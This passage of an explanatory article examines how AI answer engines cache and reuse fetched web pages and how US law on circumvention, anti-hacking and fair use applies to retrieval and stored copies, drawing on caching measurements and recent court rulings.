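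Another test covered popular homepages that change often. Where a page set a limit on reuse, 76% of Anthropic's answers came from a copy older than the limit. For pages marked private, the figure was 81%. This evidence is unusually direct because Anthropic's tool reports when it retrieved each page.

Whenever the three developer services returned to a page, they downloaded all of it again without checking whether a stored copy was still current. The test servers supported this check, which needs only a short "304" reply if the page hasn't changed. Among the apps, only Mistral's requested the check, and it did so once.

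### How long copies last

OpenAI gave some users updated answers about 30 minutes after a page changed, while Anthropic and xAI gave outdated ones for a day or more. In a separate test, xAI downloaded a page again after 32 to 33 hours. Anthropic kept every HTML page for more than three days. Repeated questions about a page did not make OpenAI or xAI keep it longer, so neither appears to favour popular pages in the way Lin and colleagues propose.

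OpenAI's half hour does not guarantee an up-to-date answer. Even after its fetcher had downloaded a corrected page, about 60% of the answers still gave the old version. These answers used about a third fewer input tokens than the updated ones, as if the model had not received the new page. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tool answers from the copy it already has and saves the new download for the next user. Ordinary caches sometimes do this to save time, but the researchers could not see inside OpenAI's system and call their explanation a guess. If they are right, a person whose question caused a visit in the publisher's log may not have received an answer based on the page fetched during that visit.

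The test pages were new and obscure, so the researchers also asked about eight public sources whose values only rise, such as the length of a blockchain, which let them work out how old each answer was. They asked every 45 minutes for about three days. On most of the sources, Google's answers were nearly current, OpenAI's were about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. A typical age of eleven hours suggests that Anthropic replaced its copies roughly once a day, sooner than it replaced the HTML test pages. The difference may be because these sources return plain text or data instead of HTML.

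Such delays fit poorly with how companies describe their products. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* quotes Perplexity's promise that its content comes from the web "in real time", and Anthropic's statement that its search tool gives Claude access to "real-time Web content". Anthropic's delays, however, are in its separate fetch tool, whose documentation warns that cached content may not be the latest. The study has no figures on how long Perplexity keeps pages, but Seiden and colleagues found that Perplexity was one of the chatbots still using text from sites that had been offline for two weeks.

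### Stored failures

The services also store errors. Chen and colleagues made new pages return an error the first time a service requested them, then repaired the pages and queried the service again.

After a broken page was repaired, Anthropic sent no new request before the test ended, up to about 11 hours later. It kept reporting that the page was broken, whether the original error was a temporary server fault, a refusal or a missing page. OpenAI sent no new request for about 25 minutes. It then fetched the repaired page, but in 70% of those trials its answer still described the original error. xAI quickly detected the end of a server fault or refusal, but behaved like Anthropic when the server had reported a page missing.

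If somebody asks about the magazine's new heat-pump tests during a one-minute server fault, the tests could therefore be missing from Claude's answers for the rest of the day. Storing a failure is worse than storing an old copy, because users are told that a working page is unavailable instead of at least seeing what the publisher once wrote.

### From test pages to ordinary questions

The study explains well what happens when a user supplies a web address, but most people only ask a question, and the engine then may or may not open any pages. Resoneo (2026), a search consultancy that reverse-engineered ChatGPT, examined 493 answers from the free version and found that ChatGPT worked from search results without opening any pages. Even in the paid version's slower "thinking" mode, it opened pages in only one conversation in six.

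Other research found far more fetching. Chen and colleagues cite *Are LLM Web Search Engines Sustainable?* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT and Claude by Sayyid-Ali, Khan and Bhatti, in which one question could trigger 10 to 40 fetches. According to *From Crawled to Published*, the same audit found that OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking model cited about one page for every five it accessed. The two studies may have looked at different modes or at different versions of a product that changes often. If most free answers come from search results, though, the age of OpenAI's search index matters more to the magazine than the half-hour timer on OpenAI's page cache.

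The audit also found that the services reused a fetched page for about 10 to 15 minutes from the same address, at most half the more recent figure for OpenAI. As early as March 2025, Scrunch AI (2025), which sells software for tracking how AI services present brands, noticed that ChatGPT-User had stopped making new page requests for every query. The company had expected this because retrieval made up a growing share of the cost of running such a service.

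Chen and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Both of their servers used new domains, and a company might treat an established magazine differently. They could see only requests and answers, so they don't know whether the stores hold raw pages, extracted text or chunks, or whether a copy disappears because it expires or because the company needs the space. Anthropic's change in October also shows how quickly such results can go out of date.

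### A correction at 10:05

Suppose the magazine's page wrongly gives a heat pump's cut-out temperature as minus 18 degrees instead of minus 28. At 10:00 someone asks each service about the page, and each service fetches it. At 10:05 the magazine corrects the figure. Other customers ask about the same page at 10:20, at 11:00 and at 10:00 the next day. If the services treated the magazine as they treated the test sites, customers using the developer interfaces would get the following answers.

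| Service | 10:20 | 11:00 | 10:00 the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Minus 18 | Either figure, after a new request | Probably minus 28 |
| Anthropic | Minus 18 | Minus 18 | Probably minus 18 |
| Anthropic, if the page is marked no-store | Minus 28 | Minus 28 | Minus 28 |
| xAI | Minus 18 | Minus 18 | Probably minus 18 |
| Google | Minus 28 | Minus 28 | Minus 28 |

At 11:00 OpenAI's fetcher downloads the magazine's correction, but the customer who asked may still be told minus 18. A customer who asks the next morning benefits from that download. If nobody had asked at 11:00, the next morning's customer might have been given the outdated figure, because the download would again have come too late.

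xAI would probably return to the magazine at about 18:00 on the second day. Anthropic might take until the fourth day or later. The results from public sources suggest that both could be quicker with some real sites, which is why the last column is uncertain. Google's row is uncertain too, because an established page may already be in its index and the tests used new pages.

An ordinary shared cache that followed a ten-minute max-age would have checked with the magazine before answering the customer at 10:20. The magazine could send that instruction to all four services, but it had no effect on OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI in the tests.

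The evidence for the apps covers only the first 15 minutes. ChatGPT or Claude would give a user the figure of minus 18 at 10:14 because someone else had asked at 10:00. Gemini's app would give the old figure again at 10:07 to the person who asked at 10:00, but would give another user the corrected one.

### How closely the stores resemble shared caches

The standard defines a shared cache as one that stores responses for reuse by more than one user. The developer services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do this, or something very close to it, and so do the ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral apps. Of the three developer services, OpenAI's keeps pages for the most conventional length of time. Anthropic's keeps them longest, but it is also the only one that follows any of the publisher's caching instructions, tells developers how old a copy is and lets them request a fresh one. The Grok app sometimes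 shares pages between users. In the logs, DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI appear to fetch pages live, though they could be storing pages without reusing them.

Answer engines resemble ordinary caches less in what the user receives. An ordinary cache delivers the magazine's page, including the test date and any correction notice, and must attach an Age header when it reuses a copy without checking for a newer version. An answer engine writes new text, and none of the services tested showed users whether it came from a live page or a three-day-old copy, so a reader who sees minus 18 has no reason to suspect that the magazine has withdrawn the figure.

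Ignoring Cache-Control is a more serious difference. Engineers would consider an ordinary shared cache faulty if it kept pages marked no-store, and the American safe harbour for caching depends partly on following a publisher's rules for refreshing pages. The companies can answer that their stores are not HTTP caches, but that makes it harder to defend reuse on the grounds that the web has always relied on caching.

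When an engine answers from a stored copy, it also sends the publisher no request and runs none of the page's scripts, so the publisher cannot count the reader or show advertisements. Ordinary caches hide requests from the publisher's server too, but the page's scripts still run in each reader's browser. A publisher who charges for each fetch is paid once, however many answers use the copy. Full compliance with max-age would not change this, because the directive limits how long a copy can be reused but not how many readers it can serve. Chen and colleagues could show that reuse happens but not how often, which only the companies know.

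The existing rules would fit engines even less well if they cached passages instead of whole pages. Hua and Xiao's *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026) points out that web caches find pages by address, while language models look for passages by meaning. In the paper's data, 32% to 55% of the passages retrieved for a new query had come up earlier in the same task, so a cache of passages could save a lot of work. One answer might then combine passages from several publishers, each with a different expiry time. Under HTTP, when the magazine corrects a single number, every stored copy of the old page becomes out of date, but the standard has no rule for a passage that an engine has separated from its page.

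## When the fetch itself breaks the law

How long an answer engine keeps a page matters mainly under copyright law, which governs copying. United States law also limits how the engine can get the page, and a company can break those limits even if it deletes the page immediately and quotes none of it in its answer. Most recent disputes concern section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 with pirated films and software in mind.

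### Digital locks

Section 1201(a)(1) forbids circumventing a "technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, which lawyers call an access control. In its ordinary operation, the measure must require "information, or a process or a treatment", applied with the copyright owner's authority, before anyone can reach the work. A password is information, and decrypting a DVD is a process. Circumvention means decrypting the work, or avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the owner's authority.

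A plaintiff therefore has to show that a measure protected a copyrighted work with the owner's authority and that the defendant got around it. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the defendant copied anything. Section 1201(a)(2) separately forbids supplying tools or services for getting past access controls, and section 1201(b) forbids supplying them for defeating measures that stop people from copying a work they have already accessed.

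Circumvention is a separate wrong, so a fair use of the work afterwards does not excuse it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software for decrypting DVDs, the federal appeals court that covers New York held that the DMCA targets the breaking of digital protections and does not regulate how people use the work afterwards. The operator of an engine that gets around the magazine's paywall may therefore have a good defence to infringement and still owe damages for the circumvention.

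Appeals courts disagree about whether circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement to be illegal. The Federal Circuit required some connection in a 2004 case about garage door openers. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that requirement in 2010.

### Robots.txt as a "keep off the grass" sign

Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, PCMag and Mashable, brought a section 1201 claim against OpenAI. It alleged that OpenAI ignored robots.txt instructions not to crawl its sites with GPTBot, which collects training data. District Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* on 15 December 2025 and gave two reasons.

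Stein's first reason was that robots.txt does not control access. Stein compared it to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", which doesn't stop anyone from walking on the lawn. A crawler can disregard the request and open the page without applying any information or process. The second reason was that disregarding a request isn't circumvention. A defendant has to disable or void the measure, which is comparable to decrypting a file or hacking into a computer.

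Ziff Davis then proposed a stronger complaint, which the commentator Barry Sookman quotes at length. It alleged that OpenAI had encouraged sites to use robots.txt against GPTBot, found that obeying the file hindered its work, and reconfigured the bot to ignore it. Three days after the first ruling, Stein refused the amendment as futile. He reasoned that the allegations, even if true, showed that the file has no effect unless the bot's maker chooses to obey it.

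Robots.txt can still be part of an access control if another system enforces it. In a 2007 case that Ziff Davis cited, the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, blocked users from seeing archived pages that a site's robots.txt covered. The court treated the file as an access control but warned against applying its finding to robots.txt in general.

Stein's ruling comes from one trial court, but it is consistent with the robots.txt standard, under which the file's rules are not a form of access authorisation. If other judges follow the ruling, a publisher that relies on robots.txt alone will have no claim under section 1201 against any fetcher, whatever the company running it promised.

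### Reddit's test post

Reddit's case concerns a barrier that does block bots. In October 2025 it sued Perplexity and three scraping companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, in federal court in New York. Reddit (2025) says it keeps such scrapers off its own site, so they take its text from Google's search results instead. According to its complaint, the three companies opened almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* (2025) reported that Perplexity was allegedly buying the data from at least one of them.

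Google protects its results pages with SearchGuard, a system it launched in January 2025. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*, SearchGuard sends an unrecognised visitor a JavaScript challenge that requires the browser to return information about itself and its user. An ordinary browser does this without the user noticing. Programs that send queries in bulk usually can't, and SearchGuard denies them access. Google alleges that SerpApi makes its queries look human and, after solving one challenge, passes the resulting authorisation to other browsers that never solved any.

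Reddit published a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl, to check whether Perplexity was using text from Google's results. Perplexity's answers contained the post's content within hours, according to an account of the complaint quoted in Daring Fireball's *Reddit Files Lawsuit Accusing 'Data Scraper' Companies of Stealing Its Information* (2025). Seiden and colleagues used canary tokens in a similar way. The result is good evidence that the text passed through Google, but Reddit also needs to prove who opened the results page and how they got past SearchGuard, which the test can't show.

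Reddit had a practical reason to sue over access. Its users own the copyright in most posts, and only an owner or exclusive licensee can sue for infringement, but "any person injured" by circumvention can sue under the DMCA.

### The ruling of 31 July 2026

SerpApi and Perplexity asked Judge Paul Engelmayer to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Engelmayer decided which claims could continue but not whether anyone had broken the law. *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a summary of the decision by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, gives these results.

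| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| SerpApi and Perplexity circumvented an access control | Continues |
| SerpApi supplied a tool for getting past an access control | Continues |
| SerpApi supplied a tool for defeating copy protection | Dismissed, because SearchGuard controls access and not what people do with the text |
| Civil conspiracy | Continues |
| Unjust enrichment and unfair competition | Dismissed, because federal copyright law displaces them |

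The main dispute was whether a page that anyone can read has a lock at all. According to PPC Land's *SerpApi pushes to kill Reddit's DMCA suit over Google scraping*, SerpApi argued that it does not, and that imitating a human visitor is nothing like decryption or bypassing a password. The argument draws on *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a case about printer cartridges, in which an appeals court reasoned that a lock on the back door of a house does not control access if the front door has no lock.

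Engelmayer answered by comparing SearchGuard to a facial-recognition system that opens a home to its residents but not to other visitors. His analogy seems the better one, because SearchGuard also controls human readers' access. A reader's browser may have to answer the challenge too, and it succeeds so easily that the reader never sees it.

Although SearchGuard is easy to get past, it works differently from robots.txt. A bot can ignore robots.txt and still get the page, but it gets nothing if it ignores SearchGuard's challenge. To get in, it has to pose as a person or reuse a solved challenge, which is the sort of affirmative step that Stein found missing in Ziff Davis's complaint.

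SerpApi also argued that search snippets are too short to be protected by copyright. Engelmayer held that the rule against copyright in short phrases covers names, titles and slogans of one to four words. The Reddit excerpts were several sentences long, and he found it plausible that at least some were creative enough to qualify.

The ruling weakens Perplexity's argument that sites should treat a user's bot like the user. Under Engelmayer's reasoning, a site can admit the person and exclude the bot, and a company that disguises the bot to get past that check risks liability. So the most serious part of Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity was that its bot posed as a Chrome browser, rather than that it ignored robots.txt. Reddit also accuses SerpApi of using fake browser names, among other methods. Perplexity disputes Cloudflare's account, and even if the account is accurate, a disguise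 bypasses nothing on a site that has no barrier.

### Google's own suit

Google sued SerpApi over SearchGuard in California in December 2025 and has lost twice. On 20 July 2026, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the part of the case covering ordinary results, and Google cannot bring that claim again. Google had described its results as compilations of publicly available information that only sometimes come with copyrighted content. The judge held that SearchGuard does not control access to a protected work when a page contains nothing copyrighted.

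She let Google amend its claim over licensed material, such as the pictures in the information boxes beside its results. The problem with that claim was that Google had not given any facts to show that the pictures' owners had authorised it to protect them with SearchGuard.

In its amended complaint in August, Google cited four sources of permission: its licence from Reddit, agreements with two unnamed companies, and its own privacy policy. The judge rejected all four on 9 November, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). She did not rule that SerpApi's scraping is lawful (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*). The case would end for good unless Google amended its complaint again by 30 November. In early December it was unclear whether Google had done so.

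The two judges agree on SerpApi's methods. Gonzalez Rogers found that disguising automated queries and reusing a solved challenge would count as circumvention, and that Google was entitled to sue over it. The judges differ over what permission copyright owners must have given. Engelmayer held that they need only have authorised access controls in general. He thought it impractical to expect companies to update their licences whenever one of them adopts a new security method, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Pixel Envy's *SerpApi's Motion to Dismiss Reddit Lawsuit Fails*. He also distinguished the July decision in Google's case, because Reddit had described specific restrictions in its agreement with Google, while Google had said little more than that it had licences.

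That explanation became harder to defend in November, when Gonzalez Rogers considered the Reddit licence herself and still found no authority for SearchGuard. The courts may have differed partly because of how Google presented the licence. In its August brief, SerpApi (2026) complained that Google had quoted Reddit's description of the agreement from the New York lawsuit instead of producing or paraphrasing the agreement itself. Neither trial court has to follow the other, so the disagreement could last until an appeals court takes it up.

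To show that SearchGuard protects copyrighted works, Google has to say that its results pages are full of other people's writing and pictures. According to Novaknown, Meredith Rose of the nonprofit Public Knowledge told Ars Technica that Google had talked itself "into a little bit of a corner".

The heat-pump magazine could have trouble using Reddit's theory, because it would have to show that SearchGuard operates with its authority. It lets Google's crawler in but probably has no contract requiring Google to protect its text. It would do better to put a bot check on its own server. The magazine owns the articles, so it would avoid the question that defeated Google, although a scraper could still take whatever Google shows of them.

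### Buying pages from a scraper

Perplexity argued that Reddit had sued the wrong company. It said that Section 1201's ban on circumvention doesn't make anyone liable for another person's act, and that buying scraped data is not circumvention. Perplexity called the series of steps between itself and the alleged wrongdoing a "daisy chain" (Bloomberg Law, *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims*, 2026).

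Engelmayer didn't accept that Perplexity was only a buyer, because Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity set the search parameters and ran the queries itself with SerpApi's tool. On that account, SerpApi would be the supplier of a circumvention tool and Perplexity its user, and the DMCA has a provision for each. He also accepted that Reddit might have lost money because SerpApi's tool removed Perplexity's incentive to pay for a licence, as other AI companies had.

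A buyer's position therefore depends on what it buys. An engine that sends a query through a scraper's tool each time somebody asks a question is in much the same position as Perplexity. One that buys a finished collection of pages, without choosing or running the searches, has a better argument that somebody else did any circumventing. It could still be liable, because the conspiracy claim, which rests on an agreement to circumvent, also survived. Still, a company that fills a standing index from a scraper's old files may be safer under section 1201 than one that buys a page to answer a particular question.

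An engine that gets its results from a search company under an agreement has nothing to circumvent. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an engine has such an agreement. Canary tokens, for instance, can identify Googlebot as the crawler, but they can't show how the text got from Google to the chatbot.

### Public pages, logins and site terms

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had looked up a number plate in a police database for money. The Supreme Court held that his improper purpose did not make the search a violation, because he was entitled to use the database. The Court described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot access a system or an area within it.

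In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied this idea to scraping. The analytics company hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn had told it to stop. In a preliminary ruling, the court concluded that the anti-hacking law probably doesn't cover pages that anyone can open without logging in, since such pages have no gate. LinkedIn's technical systems against bots didn't change the court's view. A bot check on a public page might therefore count as a lock under section 1201 even though the page has no gate under the anti-hacking law. This helps explain why platforms now prefer the DMCA.

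A site can also forbid scraping in its terms of use, but those terms bind only visitors who have agreed to them, and someone who never logs in may not have done so. According to SerpApi's brief, a federal judge in California rejected Meta's reading of its own terms in *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024) and found that scraping public data was not "unauthorized". But in LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through workers who used fake accounts.

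Even terms that bind a scraper may not help a site, because of preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state claims that cover the same ground. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup dismissed X's claims over the copying and sale of public posts. He held that X could not use its terms to create a private copyright system over posts its users own. Stein and Engelmayer dismissed the unjust enrichment claims of Ziff Davis and Reddit on similar grounds. The conspiracy claim against SerpApi and Perplexity survived because an agreement to circumvent involves more than copying. Appeals courts differ on how often copyright law displaces a contract claim.

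A paywall strengthens the publisher's position on nearly all of these points. It blocks anyone without a subscription, subscribers have agreed to terms, and a password is a standard example of an access control. The exception may be a paywall that sends every visitor the whole article and then uses JavaScript to cover it. A fetcher that never runs the page's scripts receives the text without doing anything to bypass the paywall. On Stein's reasoning, that might not be circumvention, although his case was not about paywalls.

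### The same page, deleted or kept

None of these rules depends on how long the engine keeps the page. The likely outcomes for the heat-pump tests under section 1201 are as follows.

| How the engine got the page | What it did with the copy | Likely claim over access? |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised its fetcher to get past the magazine's bot check | Deleted it after one answer | Yes |
| Used a subscriber's password without permission | Deleted it after one answer | Arguable, since some courts do not treat using a valid password as circumvention |
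| Ignored robots.txt on an open page | Shared it with other users for three days | No, if courts follow Stein |
| Crawled the page with the magazine's permission | Kept it in an index for a year | No |

A live fetch can be unlawful even if the engine stores nothing, and a company can lawfully obtain a page that it then keeps for years. Copyright law determines whether the company may keep and use that copy.

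Storage played a small part in Engelmayer's ruling, in his discussion of harm. Reddit lets users delete their posts, which he thought helps people speak candidly about subjects such as addiction and mental health. He accepted that getting around this feature could damage Reddit's reputation. A copy that outlasts a deleted post would make that harm worse, but it would not turn a lawful fetch into circumvention.

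The way the DMCA calculates damages even favours engines that store pages. A plaintiff can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. SerpApi calculated that the minimum, applied to Google's count of its queries, would come to $7.06 trillion, although SerpApi's annual revenue is only a few million dollars. Suppose fifty people ask about the magazine's tests and the engine has to defeat a bot check to read them. If a court counted every fetch as one act, an engine that fetched the page live for each person would owe at least $10,000, while one that fetched it once and answered the rest from a shared cache would owe as little as $200.

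## United States copyright law and the stored copy

Copyright owners have the exclusive right to reproduce their work or to let others do so. An answer engine can therefore infringe by copying the magazine's heat-pump tests, even if it bypasses no access controls to fetch them. Infringement depends on whether what it holds is legally a copy and, if so, whether a defence applies. The main defence is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Judges have applied it to search engines, news monitoring services and the training of language models, but apparently not yet to an answer engine's retrieval of web pages.

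### How long a page must last to be a copy

The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", which means stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it "for a period of more than transitory duration". The Act sets no minimum duration. The work can be perceived or reproduced with the help of a machine, so text on a server's disk counts.

Two appeals courts have ruled on short-lived copies. In *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* (1993), the Ninth Circuit held that a repair company copied software by loading it into a computer's working memory, which empties when the power goes off. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that television data passing through a buffer for at most 1.2 seconds was not fixed. Whether a copy lasting between about a second and a few minutes is fixed remains open to argument.

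A standing index and the shared page caches all keep pages well past that limit. OpenAI's cache holds them for half an hour and Anthropic's for days. Live fetching is harder to classify. The page's text has to stay in memory while the engine converts it and the model writes an answer, which may take several seconds, or minutes for a long research task. The whole page is also in memory at once, whereas the television buffer held only a small part of each programme at a time. So a live fetch probably makes a copy too, especially if the engine keeps the text with the conversation for follow-up questions.

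The form of storage also matters. A company that kept only embeddings could argue that it held no copy, as long as nobody could reconstruct the text from them. That argument would be harder to make about a model-side cache, because the model can reproduce text from it.

The number of copies affects damages for infringement much less than the number of circumventions affects damages under section 1201. Statutory damages for infringement range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, however many times the defendant copied the work. An engine that fetches the magazine's article live for fifty people therefore faces the same range as one that fetches it once and keeps it.

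### The fair use factors

Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors, which judges weigh together:

- **The purpose and character of the use**, including whether it is commercial. Judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a further purpose or different character from the original.
- **The nature of the work.** Copying from published, factual work is easier to defend than copying from fiction or unpublished papers.
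- **The amount used**, compared with the work as a whole.
- **The effect on the market** for the work, or on its value.

Fair use is a defence, so the company has to prove it. The Supreme Court made that harder for some companies in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Warhol had made a silkscreen portrait of the musician Prince from a photograph, and his foundation licensed it to a magazine. The Court held that the first factor favoured the photographer, because both pictures served to illustrate magazine stories about Prince. When a commercial use shares the original's purpose, the new user needs another justification for the copying. The Court also examined only the use that the photographer had challenged, not Warhol's work in general. Under that approach, a court could reach different results for an engine's index, the text in its model's input and its finished answer.

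### What earlier services stored and showed

Six decisions do most of the work in arguments about answer engines.

| Case | What the company stored | What its users saw | Fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (Ninth Circuit, 2003) | Thumbnails of photographs, after deleting the full-size copies it made them from | Thumbnails in search results | Yes |
| *Field v. Google* (Nevada trial court, 2006) | Whole web pages, for about 14 to 20 days | The whole page, if they clicked a "Cached" link | Yes |
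| *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (Ninth Circuit, 2007) | Thumbnails | Thumbnails from Google, and full-size images from other sites' servers | Probably, in a preliminary ruling on the thumbnails |
| *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (New York trial court, 2013) | An index of news articles | Headlines, opening lines and the text around a search term | No |
| *Authors Guild v. Google* (Second Circuit, 2015) | The full text of more than 20 million books, with no end date | Snippets of about an eighth of a page | Yes |
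| *Fox News v. TVEyes* (Second Circuit, 2018) | Everything broadcast on more than 1,400 channels, for 32 days | Clips of up to ten minutes | No |

What each company gave its users explains these results much better than how long it kept its copies. Google could keep entire books indefinitely, while TVEyes lost over recordings that it normally deleted after a month.

In *Kelly*, a photographer sued an image search engine. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that people look at photographs for their artistic value but use thumbnails to find things, and that a thumbnail is too coarse to enlarge and use in place of the original. It applied the same reasoning to Google's thumbnails in *Perfect 10*, even though the plaintiff sold small versions of its pictures for mobile phones. Nobody had shown that any phone user had downloaded a thumbnail from Google instead of buying a picture from the plaintiff.

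The plaintiff in *Perfect 10* also objected to browser caching, in which a user's browser automatically stores copies of the pictures the user views. The court found that this was probably fair use, because the copying was automatic, noncommercial, and no more than a browser needed to reach the internet efficiently. An answer-engine company could cite this finding to defend live fetching, but it would help less in defending a commercial store that the company shares between customers.

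*Authors Guild*, usually called the Google Books case, is the most useful precedent for anyone who wants to keep a large store of other people's text. Google had scanned the books without asking their authors. The Second Circuit held that a searchable index gave people information about the books, such as which ones used a certain phrase, and that snippets helped them decide whether a book was worth getting. Google's limits on what searchers could see mattered a good deal to the decision. Searchers saw at most three snippets from a book for any search term, and some pages never appeared. Researchers working for the plaintiffs tried for weeks and could assemble only about 16% of a book.

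Google also turned snippets off for dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, because one snippet could be all that a reader wanted from them. Answer engines have no equivalent restriction, and they are good at supplying short, self-contained text such as a dictionary entry or a table of heat-pump temperatures. One of the companies suing Perplexity is a dictionary publisher.

### Field v. Google

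*Field* is the only one of the six cases about cached web pages, so companies that store pages cite it often. Blake Field, a lawyer, put 51 of his poems and stories on his website, where anyone could read them for free. Google's crawler copied the pages, and a "Cached" link in the search results let people open Google's copy. Field sued Google over those links.

Site owners could already use a "noarchive" tag in a page's code to stop Google from offering a cached copy while still having the page listed. Field knew about the tag and left it out. He also set his robots.txt file to allow all crawlers. The court found that he had set out to manufacture a claim against Google.

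Google won on every ground it raised. The court held that Google had not itself made the copies that Field complained of, because a user's click caused Google's system to send each one automatically. It also held that:

- **Field had given Google an implied licence**, meaning permission that a court infers from conduct. He knew what Google would do with his pages and how to stop it, and he chose not to. For similar reasons, he could not encourage the copying and then sue over it.
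- **The cached pages were fair use.** They let people read a page when the original was offline, see how it had changed, and find their search terms in it. A notice at the top explained that the page was a snapshot and linked to the current version. There was no sign of any market for Field's works.
- **The caching safe harbour applied.** The safe harbour covers "intermediate and temporary storage", and the court accepted that 14 to 20 days was temporary. It relied on an earlier case in which AOL had kept newsgroup messages for about 14 days.

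The retention period therefore mattered to the safe harbour, not to fair use. If Chen and colleagues' measurements are typical, every shared page cache they tested would fall within 14 to 20 days, but a standing index might keep pages for longer.

In other ways, answer engines are in a weaker position than Google was. Google's opt-out worked, and the court counted Google's good faith in its favour. Chen and colleagues found in tests that OpenAI and xAI kept reusing pages marked no-store. That header is at least as clear a request not to keep a page as "noarchive", though the two are not identical. Google's cached pages also showed readers the author's own work, whereas an answer engine gives them a new text.

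Field also challenged only the copies Google sent to users, not the one its crawler made, so the court did not need to decide whether the crawler's copying was lawful. An implied licence can end. In *Parker v. Yahoo* (2008), a Pennsylvania court followed *Field* but allowed part of the case to continue because the search companies had allegedly kept showing the author's pages after he sued. An engine that still answers from a stored page after its publisher has objected could face a similar claim.

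### Meltwater and TVEyes

Meltwater sold businesses a monitoring service. Its software crawled news sites and sent subscribers excerpts from articles containing their search terms. The Associated Press (AP) sued over 33 articles, and the excerpts contained between 4.5% and 61% of each one. Meltwater compared itself to a search engine, but Judge Denise Cote found that it worked more like a clipping service. Subscribers clicked through to the article from fewer than one in a thousand excerpts. AP was already selling licences to Meltwater's competitors, so unpaid copying took away income that AP could have earned.

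Cote also rejected Meltwater's defence that AP's customers had granted it an implied licence by not using robots.txt to block its crawler. She thought publishers should not bear the burden of preventing copying, and that the lack of a robots.txt rule did not establish what a crawler could do with the text.

TVEyes recorded broadcasts, used their captions to make them searchable, and charged businesses $500 a month. The Second Circuit accepted that this was somewhat transformative, since nobody could otherwise find every mention of a company across so many channels. But subscribers could watch nearly everything they wanted of Fox's programmes and save clips permanently. Their willingness to pay showed there was a market, and Fox was getting nothing from it. Fox objected to the clips but not to the searchable database, so the storage itself went unchallenged, as in *Field*.

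In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a Texaco scientist had photocopied eight journal articles, mostly to file them for later. The Second Circuit held that this was not fair use, because the copies kept articles within reach, as journal subscriptions did, and Texaco could have paid for photocopies through an existing licensing scheme. The case suggests that a company's fair use defence can fail even for copies that nobody outside the company sees, if a working market exists for such copies.

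### The suits against Perplexity

Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, and the owner of the *New York Post* sued Perplexity in October 2024. They allege that copying articles into Perplexity's index is an infringement separate from the answers. The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune sued in December 2025 over both what Perplexity copies for retrieval and what it tells users. CNN has also sued Perplexity.

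In its September 2025 complaint, Encyclopædia Britannica alleges that Perplexity copies the material for its answers from its own search index, and that the index has included all of Britannica's copyrighted content since Perplexity launched in 2022. Britannica makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that it expects to find proof but did not have it when it sued. The canary-token results make the claim plausible, since they show that Perplexity answers from stored pages. Britannica has registered copyrights covering nearly 100,000 online articles.

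Britannica goes further than the plaintiffs in *Field* or *TVEyes* by objecting to the copying of pages into the index, which it calls the curation stage. Perplexity's best precedent on this point is Google Books, where authors challenged the complete copies behind the search tool and lost.

Britannica tries to distinguish the two stores by their purpose. It quotes Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, as saying that the system is not supposed to say anything it doesn't retrieve. If the answers contain only what the stored pages supply, the store looks more like raw material for a competing reference work than a finding aid. Perplexity could also use the quotation as evidence that its system tries to report facts accurately, since copyright does not protect facts.

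Perplexity's licences weaken its position under the fourth fair-use factor, because they can be evidence of a licensing market that unlicensed copying would harm. According to Britannica, Perplexity has paid or otherwise reached agreements with *Time*, *Der Spiegel*, *Fortune*, the *Los Angeles Times* and others. AP's existing customers similarly helped it win its case against Meltwater.

In Dow Jones's case, the court refused on 21 August 2025 to dismiss the suit or move it to California. The claims could continue, but the court did not decide whether Perplexity's copying was fair use. No court appears to have ruled on fair use in any of the five suits by early December 2026.

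### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence, a startup that has since closed, trained an AI search tool for lawyers on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. The material included headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors write. The tool gave lawyers a list of court opinions and did not show them the headnotes.

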